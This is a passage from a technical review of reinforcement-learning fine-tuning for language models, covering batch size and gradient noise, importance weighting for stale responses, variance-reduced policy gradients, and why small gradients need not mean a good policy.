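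McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size does not depend on the learning rate in this way, because they define it using the best learning rate for each batch size. The square-root rule instead calculates each learning rate from a starting value, so a trainer who starts with a high one can pass the point of diminishing returns long before the batch reaches the noise scale.

Li, Quan and colleagues suggest increasing the batch size during training. In their tests, a run that started with batches of 512 and switched to 4,096 after about 25,000 responses stayed close to the performance of the best fixed batch size, and it generated three-quarters of its samples in the larger, more efficient batches.

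### Learning from gradients that are nearly all noise

"Two Clocks" also measures the noise scale directly. At saved checkpoints, the team computed the gradient over a whole batch and compared its squared length with the value expected from noise alone, which they estimated from sets of four responses. The two agreed to within 4%, so the true gradient was too small to detect. They conclude that the noise scale was above 60,000 responses at every checkpoint after the first few updates.

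The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so the cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2+\sigma^2/B}}=\frac1{\sqrt{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}}.$$

For an update on 512 responses, a noise scale of 60,000 gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{118}$, or about 0.09, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. This is an upper limit on the cosine because 60,000 is a lower limit on the noise scale. More than 99% of the squared length of such a gradient is noise. The smallest updates in the main experiments of "Two Clocks" used 64 responses, which gives a cosine of at most about 0.03.

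Training still works because the errors of different updates point in unrelated directions, while the true gradient changes slowly. After $k$ updates the useful movement has grown $k$-fold but the noise only $\sqrt k$-fold. If the true gradient stayed constant, the sum of $k$ batch gradients would have the cosine

$$\frac1{\sqrt{1+B_{\text{noise}}/(kB)}}$$

with it. For a noise scale of 60,000, that is 0.71 after 117 updates of 512 responses and 0.95 after 1,000. Only the product $kB$ appears in the formula, so many noisy updates average out the noise as well as a few precise ones do. Small batches lose nothing by comparison, as long as the policy does not change much in the meantime.

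The sideways movement does little harm if the learning rate is low. The gain from a step is proportional to $\eta$ and the loss from curvature to $\eta^2$, so for a small enough $\eta$ the gain is larger on average, however small the cosine. AdamW rescales the coordinates, so the exact cosines don't apply to its steps, but the same averaging takes place.

### Why the two studies differ

Tencent's runs needed about the same number of samples for batches between 1,024 and 8,192 responses, while the main runs in "Two Clocks" needed up to 2.3 times as many for a batch of 4,096 as for one of 512. In a further test with a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the ratio was 6.2. The two designs differ most visibly in the number of updates per batch. At the middle learning rate, going from one update to eight raised the exponent from 0.13 to 0.28. At the lowest rate, the same change made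 no clear difference, with exponents of 0.17 and 0.15. Even with a single update per batch, as at Tencent, the larger batch in "Two Clocks" needed 20% to 45% more samples.

Tencent may have measured too rarely to detect a penalty of that size. Its checkpoints were about 40,000 responses apart, and most of its runs reached the target at the same checkpoint. In "Two Clocks", the runs at the lowest learning rate with eight updates per batch reached 15% accuracy after 22,000 and 30,000 responses, fewer than Tencent's runs had used by its first comparison. Tencent's smallest batch did need 17% fewer samples than the next smallest.

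Timing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. With one update per batch, the accuracy curves in "Two Clocks" were about two percentage points apart on average throughout training, a gap that would probably have been visible against Tencent's one-point band. The models and data also differ. Tencent trained a much larger model that already solved many competition problems, and chose prompts that the model solved about half the time. The 1.5B model trained on unfiltered prompts, and many of its groups presumably had identical rewards and contributed no gradient. That would raise the noise per response and may partly explain why its noise scale is higher than the 30,000 that Tencent's gradient lengths imply.

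No one has yet run both designs on the same model. Neither team searched for the best learning rate at each batch size, so neither measured the critical batch size as McCandlish and colleagues defined it. A larger batch that fell behind under the square-root rule might have kept up with a different learning rate.

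## Reusing responses from an older policy

The convergence guarantee requires the current policy to generate every response in the batch, regardless of batch size. This is slow because the model generates one token at a time and some responses are far longer than others. In *synchronous* training, the update can't begin until the longest response is finished, so hardware that finishes earlier sits idle. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this idle time is substantial in reasoning and tool use, where a few responses are very long.

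Training takes less time if each batch is used for several updates, as in the main runs of "Two Clocks", or if generation and training run in parallel. In such parallel, or *asynchronous*, training, a response may be several updates old by the time the model trains on it. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a fixed cap on that delay. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier asynchronous systems that ran up to three times as fast as synchronous ones. It also notes that even in synchronous training, the software that generates responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

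Old responses violate that requirement, so the premise that the gradient estimate is unbiased no longer holds. Suppose the two-outcome model succeeded with probability $q=0.1$ when it generated a response and now succeeds with probability $p=0.2$. The REINFORCE estimate then averages $q(1-p)=0.08$, half the true gradient of $p(1-p)=0.16$.

### Importance weights

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated a response and $\pi_\theta$ the current policy. The *importance weight* of the response is

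$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each gradient estimate by its weight removes the bias. For a fixed prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w\,R\,S]=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,S=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R\,S=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R\,S].$$

This requires $\mu$ to give positive probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce. The same argument shows that $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[wS]=0$, so a baseline still causes no bias. In the example, a success has weight $0.2/0.1=2$, which restores the missing half of the gradient.

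The weights add variance of their own:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)^2-1=\sum_y\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}-1.$$

The right side is the *chi-square divergence* between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and large when the current policy favors responses that the old one rarely produced. For two outcomes it equals $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$, or 0.11 in the example.

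Weighting also can't make old responses as informative as new ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, the same argument as before shows that the lower bound on the ratio of variance to squared gradient changes from $(1-p)/p$ to $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the old policy's success probability. In the example, the ratio is 9, compared with 4 for fresh responses.

### Long responses and unbounded weights

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' weights, each of which averages 1 given the text before it. If the token weights are independent with variance $v$, then each has mean square $1+v$, and for $n$ tokens

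$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=(1+v)^n-1.$$

With $v=0.001$, a typical token's probability has changed by only about 3%, but the variance of the response weight is 1.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 21,900 for one of 10,000 tokens.

In the longer case, the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with mean −5 and variance 10. The median weight is therefore about 0.007, although the mean is 1. About one response in 1,300 has a weight above 148, and these rare responses contribute half of the mean. A batch of 512 responses will usually contain none of them, and its gradient estimate will then be far too small. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because an occasional batch gives an enormous estimate.

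Real token weights are not independent, and $v$ is close to zero wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token. The value of $v$ also depends on how far the policy has moved. After a small parameter change $d$, the weight is about $1+S^{\top}d$, so its variance $v$ is about $\mathbb{E}[(S^{\top}d)^2]$. Doubling $d$ therefore roughly quadruples $v$. If $v$ rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the variance for 1,000 tokens rises from 1.7 to 53.

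For some policies the variance is infinite. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of a policy whose action is a normally distributed number with a fixed mean. If the old standard deviation is $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and the new one is $\sigma_{\text{new}}$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}\sqrt{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2-\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}}-1$$

as long as $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2<2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2$. Widening the distribution by 30% gives a variance of 0.38. Widening it by 42% makes the variance infinite, because the squared weight grows faster than the old distribution's tail shrinks.

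For a language model, the variance of the weights is finite for any two policies, just as the gradient variance is finite at any single $\theta$. But no single bound holds for all pairs of policies. In the two-outcome formula, the variance grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

### Trading variance for bias

Most trainers avoid the product by multiplying each token's score by that token's weight alone. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes this as standard practice and as an approximation. The weights then stay close to 1 however long the response is, but they no longer correct for the rest of it. According to *COPC*, one source of bias is the text that follows the token, which the old policy wrote and which determines the reward.

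This bias can reverse an update. Suppose the first token chooses between two methods with equal probability under both policies. Method *b* always earns 0.5. Method *a* earns 1 if the model carries it out correctly and 0 otherwise. The old policy carried it out correctly 25% of the time, and the current one does so 75% of the time. Method *a* now earns 0.75 on average, so the true gradient for the first token is $\tfrac14(0.75-0.5)=0.0625$, which makes method *a* more likely. The per-token estimate gives the first token a weight of 1 and uses the old policy's rewards, so it averages $\tfrac14(0.25-0.5)=-0.0625$ and makes the better method less likely.

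Other remedies limit large weights. *Truncation* replaces any weight above a cap $c$ with $c$, while *masking* discards the response or token. The clipping in PPO and GRPO is a one-sided form of masking that sets a token's gradient to zero when its weight is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and the update would push it further out. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* notes that a token with a very large weight keeps its full gradient if its response scored below the baseline, so clipping does not control the variance of gradients computed from old data.

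The two-outcome model shows the price of each remedy. Suppose that success has become five times as likely, from $q=0.1$ to $p=0.5$, so that the true gradient is 0.25 and a success has weight 5:

| Treatment of the weight | Average estimate | Variance per response | Mean squared error, 10 responses | Mean squared error, 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |
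| Truncated at 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Masked above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| No weight | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Truncation gives the most accurate gradient with 10 responses. With more than 21, the full weight is better, because averaging over more responses reduces variance but not bias. Masking discards every success here, so the policy learns nothing.

Several methods combine these ideas. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), CISPO truncates token weights, GSPO normalizes each response's weight for length and then clips it, and M2PO masks outlying tokens until the mean squared weight in the batch falls below a threshold.

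*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* extends the convergence guarantee to such estimators. Its bound on the mean squared gradient has three terms: one that shrinks as training continues, one proportional to the learning rate times the estimator's mean squared length, and the average squared bias. Full weights make the bias zero but can make the second term very large. If the weights are capped to control that term, delay affects the bound only through the bias.

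The bias grows with delay because the policy changes more between generating a response and learning from it. With a delay of $\tau$ updates and a learning rate of $\eta$, the squared bias grows at most as $(\eta\tau)^4$, so a lower learning rate limits the bias from old responses. Ignoring constants, a run of $T$ updates keeps the usual convergence rate for delays up to about $T^{3/8}$, which is 32 updates in a run of 10,000. The analysis assumes that delay does not affect which responses arrive. A system that drops late responses violates this assumption because the responses it drops tend to be long.

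The paper also proposes a gentler cap, GMC-GRPO, which limits the average weight of a group instead of each weight. If the average is too high, the method scales down all the weights in the group by the same factor. Since the expected weight is 1, the average of a large group rarely exceeds the cap, and the bias vanishes as groups grow if individual weights are bounded. Capping each response separately can leave a bias however large the group is.

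### The "Stable Asynchrony" method

Huang and colleagues keep whole-response weights, truncate them at 8, and adjust the learning rate and baseline to the variance that remains. They measure the damage from uneven weights by the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_iw_i\big)^2}{\sum_iw_i^2},$$

which equals the batch size $B$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. If one response in a batch of 100 has weight 50 and the rest have weight 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4. Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), applies the square-root rule for learning rates with this number in place of $B$. Compared with a batch of equal weights, the example would get about a fifth of the learning rate.

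The second part of VCPO is the baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted estimate:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2R\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}.$$

This baseline is the earlier optimal one with an extra factor of $w^2$. In the two-outcome example with $q=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, it equals 0.9, and both outcomes give an estimate of exactly 0.25. VCPO computes this average from the batch it is training on, which causes some bias. If one response dominates the sums, the baseline is close to that response's reward and nearly cancels its update. Like clipping, this shrinks the updates from the noisiest responses most.

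The formula requires the length of every response's full gradient. A direct implementation would run backpropagation twice, doubling its time. VCPO instead accumulates two sums in a single pass, one of weighted scores and one of weighted scores times rewards, and combines them once it knows the baseline. This adds 19% to the time of a training step and 14% to memory use.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and problems that the model could solve with the help of tools (AIME 2025):

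| Task | Maximum delay in updates | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The largest speedup, a factor of 2.5, is partly due to a shorter run. VCPO reached its score after 220 updates, while the synchronous run used 300, so the time per update fell by a factor of 1.8. In a stress test, VCPO matched synchronous training with delays of up to 128 updates, although delays beyond 10 brought no further speedup.

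It did less well in a later comparison by the developers of GMC-GRPO. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* simulated delays that grew with response length and averaged about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others. The table gives mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaged over repeated samples:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6 | 28.0 | 36.1 |
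| VCPO | 38.8 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| TIC-GRPO (masks responses with large weights) | 37.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| GMC-GRPO | 41.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

These conditions were harsher than those in the original stress test, where 128 was the maximum delay, not the average. The strong result for masking is surprising because Huang and colleagues found that masking whole responses could discard nearly all of them. They deliberately ran that test on older GPUs, where the mismatch between generation and training is larger. The best cap probably depends on the model, the hardware and the delay.

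### Correcting a stored gradient

Importance weights can also reduce variance. Suppose that the trainer has spent a large batch on an accurate gradient estimate $\tilde v$ at parameters $\tilde\theta$, and has since moved a short distance to $\theta_t$. The gradient has changed only a little, and estimating a small change takes fewer responses than estimating the whole gradient again. *Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient* (SVRPG) draws $B$ responses from the current policy and computes

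$$v_t=\tilde v+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[g(y_i;\theta_t)-w_i\,g(y_i;\tilde\theta)\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Here the weight lets us estimate the *older* policy's gradient from the current policy's responses. The weighted term equals $\nabla J(\tilde\theta)$ on average, so the bracket equals, on average, the change in the gradient.

The same response appears in both terms, so most of the noise cancels. Suppose the two-outcome model's success probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. After a success, the first term is 0.74 and the second is $\tfrac{0.25}{0.26}\cdot0.75=0.721$. After a failure, both are zero. The variance of the difference is about 0.00007, compared with 0.105 for a fresh gradient estimate, so one response estimates the change as precisely as 1,500 responses estimate the gradient.

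SVRPG dates from 2018, and its first analysis gave the same $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate as REINFORCE. Xu, Gao and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, lowered the exponent to 10/3. In a second method, SRVR-PG, Xu and colleagues compare each policy with the one just before it instead of with a distant reference point:

$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[g(y_i;\theta_t)-w_i\,g(y_i;\theta_{t-1})\Big].$$

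The errors now accumulate from step to step, but each is small because consecutive policies are close, and this brings the rate to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Near the target the gradient has length about $\varepsilon$, so with a constant learning rate each step moves the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each correction then has variance proportional to $\varepsilon^2/B$. After $m$ corrections the accumulated variance is proportional to $m\varepsilon^2/B$, which stays at the required level of $\varepsilon^2$ if $B$ is about $m$. A cycle therefore uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ responses for the accurate gradient and $mB=m^2$ for the corrections. Setting $m=1/\varepsilon$ makes the two equal. Training needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, which is $1/\varepsilon$ cycles of $1/\varepsilon$ updates each, so the total number of responses grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

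Ignoring constants, reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes 10,000 responses at the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate, about 2,150 at $\varepsilon^{-10/3}$ and 1,000 at $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate therefore needs 10 times fewer responses than the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 100 times fewer at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Both analyses assume that one finite number bounds the variance of the importance weights for every pair of policies. This assumption fails for the normal distribution, and also for the two-outcome model when success probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

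### Defensive importance sampling

Paczolay and colleagues remove that assumption by changing which policy generates the responses. Their method, DEF-PG, exploits the fact that the trainer can still run the previous policy. For each correction, it draws a response from the current policy with probability $\alpha$ and from the previous one otherwise. The weight for the current policy is then

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}{\alpha\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\theta_{t-1}}(y\mid x)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

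The denominator contains $\alpha$ times the numerator, so the weight can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Its mean square under the mixture equals its mean under $\pi_{\theta_t}$, which is therefore also at most $1/\alpha$, and subtracting the squared mean of 1 gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)\le\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ minimizes the paper's bound. The weights then never exceed 2 and their variance is at most 1, even for the 10,000-token responses whose ordinary weights had a variance of 21,900. The defensive estimate also remains unbiased, unlike one that caps the weights by truncation.

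The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate requires the corrections to become more precise as the policies approach each other, which bounded variance alone does not guarantee. Paczolay and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the two weighted gradient estimates is at most $K^2$ times the squared distance between the parameters. They still assume bounded rewards, a smooth objective, and a single bound on the length of the token scores that holds at every $\theta$. Training every layer of a network can violate the smoothness and score assumptions unless the parameters stay in a bounded region.

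The better exponent helps only if the constant $K$ is small enough. In the earlier example with $L=10$, REINFORCE needed 80 million responses. If $K$ equals $L$, its lowest possible value when both constants are as tight as possible, the bound for DEF-PG is about 4.2 million. If $K$ is above about 190, REINFORCE has the smaller bound. The $K$ in the proof grows as the 2.5th power of response length, so making responses ten times longer raises it about 300-fold.

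When $K$ is moderate, DEF-PG has the advantage if gradients are noisy. For small $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the two bounds is about $0.19\,(L/K)\,\sigma/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma/\varepsilon$ is the square root of the gradient noise scale at the target. At the noise scale of 60,000 responses from "Two Clocks", DEF-PG would need up to 47 times fewer responses, but no one has measured $K$ for a language model.

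No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a language model. Xu and colleagues tested SRVR-PG on three small control problems: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) compared two defensive methods on the pole problem and a simulated swimmer. The method in which old gradient errors gradually decay reached high rewards in fewer episodes than a plain policy gradient. The method with occasional large batches, which is closer to DEF-PG, was less efficient.

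Cesani and colleagues list having to store two policies as a limitation. For a language model, the trainer would also have to generate text with both policies and backpropagate each response through both. The corrections are small differences between nearly equal numbers, so the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software could be larger than the corrections themselves. The proofs also cover only plain gradient steps, so they don't apply to AdamW.

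## What a small gradient says about the trained policy

The convergence guarantee ensures a small gradient, but a very bad policy can also have one. In the two-outcome model the gradient is $p(1-p)$, so a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a gradient of 0.0099, the same as a policy that succeeds 99% of the time. With a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the 1% policy is already ε-stationary, and training that starts from it could stop before the first update. A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't rule out bad policies, because a policy with success probability $\varepsilon$ has a gradient of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is always just below $\varepsilon$.

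Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, call stationarity "an extremely weak guarantee" for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. For a softmax policy with one logit per response, the squared gradient on a prompt is

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)^2\,\big(R(y)-J\big)^2.$$

If the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, that response's reward is nearly equal to $J$, and every other response has a tiny probability. All the terms in the gradient are therefore close to zero, whether the favored response is right or wrong.

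### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

Language models rarely put nearly all their probability on one long response. But a model can fail in thousands of different ways that all earn the same reward, and the gradient vanishes then too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $n$ tokens, the gradient of the expected reward on prompt $x$ satisfies

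$$\lVert\nabla J_x(\theta)\rVert\le 6\,n\,\gamma\,\operatorname{std}(R\mid x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which the network's Jacobian can stretch a vector at any position in a response. The expected reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient is small whenever the rewards barely vary, even if they are all low.

A short argument gives a sharper version. Since the score has mean zero, the gradient equals $\mathbb{E}[(R-\mathbb{E}[R])\,S]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its length by the product of two root mean squares:

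$$\lVert\nabla J_x(\theta)\rVert\le\operatorname{std}(R\mid x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\mid x\big]}\le\gamma\sqrt n\,\operatorname{std}(R\mid x).$$

The last step relies on token scores being uncorrelated. In the two-outcome model, the first inequality holds with equality. At $p=0.01$, both factors are 0.0995 and their product is 0.0099.

This obstacle is separate from sampling noise. Razin and colleagues showed this on classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set, so nearly everything the model produced earned the same low reward. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning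 on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

The two-outcome model shows why. The supervised gradient is the score of a correct response, $1-p$, which is close to 1 when the model nearly always fails. The reinforcement learning gradient has an extra factor of $p$. With exact gradients and small steps, the training time needed to reach 50% success, measured as updates times learning rate, is:

| Starting success probability | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
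|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Razin and colleagues proved the same kind of separation for linear models. The time grows at least as fast as $1/\operatorname{std}(R)^2$ for reinforcement learning, but only as the logarithm of $1/\operatorname{std}(R)$ for supervised fine-tuning.

They also looked for the problem in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low rewards that barely varied. One was NarrativeQA, where the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question about it, so its responses were about equally bad. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on this dataset, and raising the learning rate by factors of 10 to 1,000 made the result worse. With supervised fine-tuning first, it reached 0.54. A supervised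 phase with only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the steps achieved 96% of the full phase's reward.

### Reward variance and gradient variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn against confusing two quantities with similar names. *Reward variance* is the variance of the rewards that the policy earns on one prompt. It supplies the learning signal, because a prompt can't teach the model which responses to prefer unless some score better than others. Gradient variance obscures that signal. The two-outcome model with the mean reward as baseline shows how they differ:

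| Success probability | Reward variance | Squared gradient | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.0095 |
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0081 | 0.0576 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 0 |

At 50% success, the reward variance is at its maximum and the gradient variance is zero. When the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the gradient variance shrinks by a factor of about 10 and the squared gradient by a factor of about 100.

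With a group baseline, low reward variance usually shows up as uniform groups, where every reward equals the group mean and every response therefore has zero weight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because the numerator is also zero. A group of $G$ responses is uniform with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At $p=0.01$, that is 92% for groups of 8 and 53% for groups of 64.

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the average absolute difference between reward and baseline is at most the standard deviation of the reward. They see this as an advantage, because updates shrink as a model masters a task and so do less damage to its other skills. But updates are also small on a prompt that the model always fails, because the same bound applies.

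High reward variance does not guarantee a large gradient, either. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the expected gain from an update is at least proportional to the reward variance, and uses this result to justify sampling more prompts with success rates near 50%. The proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the reward variance. In the two-outcome model, the ratio of the squared gradient to the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which has no positive lower bound. In the two-layer example, where $p=1/(1+e^{-uv})$, the assumption fails even where the reward variance is highest. At $u=v=0$ the model succeeds half the time, which maximizes the variance, but the gradient is zero. Every individual REINFORCE estimate is also zero there, so training would never leave that point.

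Choosing prompts near 50% success can still be sensible, since rewards that never vary certainly provide no signal.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A small gradient does imply a good policy under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which came up in connection with baselines. Formally, some constant $\mu>0$ must satisfy, at every $\theta$,

$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2\ge2\mu\,\big(J^*-J(\theta)\big).$$

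The reward at any ε-stationary point is then within $\varepsilon^2/(2\mu)$ of the best achievable reward. The condition excludes poor local maxima, saddle points and flat regions where the reward is low.

Zhou and colleagues use it to bound the shortfall of a policy trained with an unnormalized form of GRPO. Their result follows from the one-update inequality in the convergence proof if we replace the squared gradient with its lower bound. Let $\delta_t$ be the expected shortfall after $t$ updates and $M$ the largest mean squared error of the batch gradient at any $\theta$. Then

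$$\delta_{t+1}\le\big(1-2\mu\eta+L\mu\eta^2\big)\,\delta_t+\frac{L\eta^2M}{2}.$$

Applying this $T$ times gives

$$\delta_T\le\big(1-2\mu\eta+L\mu\eta^2\big)^T\delta_0+\frac{L\eta M}{2\mu(2-L\eta)}.$$

The first term shrinks exponentially, and the second is a noise floor, now measured in reward instead of squared gradient. The bound also applies to the final policy, not to an average over the run.

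The condition greatly reduces the number of responses the guarantee requires. In the earlier example, with $L=10$, $\sigma^2=100$ and batches of 1,000, the error $M$ is 0.1. If $\mu=0.5$ and $\eta=0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.0054 after 1,000 updates, which use one million responses. The general guarantee required 80 million responses to bring the mean squared gradient down to 0.01, which for the same $\mu$ means an average shortfall of up to 0.01.

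Zhou and colleagues defend the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition as much weaker than strong concavity, which requires a single optimum and downward curvature in every direction. Many parameter settings of a large network produce the same policy, so its objective can't be strongly concave. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition allows this. For example, $J(\theta)=-\theta_1^2$ satisfies it in two dimensions, although the second parameter has no effect.

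But the condition does not allow the flat regions that softmax creates. In the two-outcome model, it requires $\mu\le p^2(1-p)/2$. The right side goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so no positive $\mu$ works for every $\theta$. When the model nearly always fails, the gradient is nearly zero but the shortfall is close to 1. When it nearly always succeeds, the squared gradient shrinks as $(1-p)^2$ but the shortfall shrinks only as $1-p$.

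If we restrict the model to success probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 and measure the shortfall from 0.99, the condition holds with $\mu=0.00005$, which is too small to be useful. With one response per update and a learning rate of 1, the noise floor is about 54, but the shortfall can't exceed 1. Lowering the floor to 0.1 requires a learning rate of about 0.002, and the first term would then take about five million updates to fall by a factor of $e$.

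The problem is worse when training on many prompts, because a policy that always solves half of them and never solves the others has almost no gradient and a shortfall of one half. The 7B model in *SPEED-RL*, which failed all 50 attempts on about a quarter of its prompts, could approach such a state by learning to solve the rest reliably. Prompts share parameters, so training on the solvable ones may also make the others solvable, which would carry training past the flat region. The condition is therefore false as a claim about a language model at every $\theta$, and is most plausible as a local description of training on prompts that the model already solves fairly often.

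### When the noise vanishes with the gradient

For bandits, theorists have proved convergence to the best policy without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Mei and colleagues study REINFORCE with one logit for each of $K$ actions. The standard proof leaves a noise floor because its bound on the noise stays constant as the gradient vanishes. They found that this bound is far too pessimistic for softmax policies, for two reasons:

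- The curvature at $\theta$ is at most $3\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert$, so the objective is nearly straight where the gradient is small.
- The mean squared length of the gradient estimate is at most a constant times $\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert$. When the policy is close to choosing one action every time, the score of that action is nearly zero and the other actions rarely occur.

The loss from noise is proportional to the curvature times the mean squared length of the gradient estimate, so it shrinks as the squared gradient, as the expected gain does. In the two-outcome model, for instance, the curvature $p(1-p)|1-2p|$ and the mean squared length $p(1-p)^2$ are both at most $p(1-p)$. A small enough constant learning rate therefore gives expected progress everywhere, with no noise floor. The mean squared gradient falls as $1/T$, so the number of samples needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$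 instead of $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

Mei and colleagues also rule out convergence to the wrong action by showing that no action's probability falls faster than about $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all updates is infinite, so the learner tries every action infinitely often, and the probability of the best action converges to 1 with certainty. The expected shortfall after $t$ updates is at most $C/t$.

Later work relaxed the restriction on the learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the policy converges to the optimum for any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to policies that compute logits from shared features, if the features satisfy certain conditions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward lost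 during learning. But this bound needs a learning rate proportional to the square of the gap in mean reward between the best and second-best actions, a requirement Lattimore calls "disappointing".

Little of this transfers to language models. The learning rate in Mei and colleagues' proof is

$$\eta=\frac{d^2}{40\,K^{3/2}R_{\max}^3},$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference between any two actions' mean rewards. With a million actions and mean rewards between −1 and 1, some two means must lie within about 0.000002 of each other, so the learning rate is at most about $10^{-22}$. A language model has vastly more than a million possible responses. A checker that awards only 0 or 1 also makes $d$ zero, although they sketch how to do without the assumption that no two actions tie.

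The constant $C$ depends on the best action's lowest probability during training. Mei and colleagues prove that in some problems the learner's shortfall stays near its initial value for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. In their simulations with ten actions, long plateaus appeared even when that probability was 2% or 3%. A training run can therefore use up its budget during a plateau, even if the learner is guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually.

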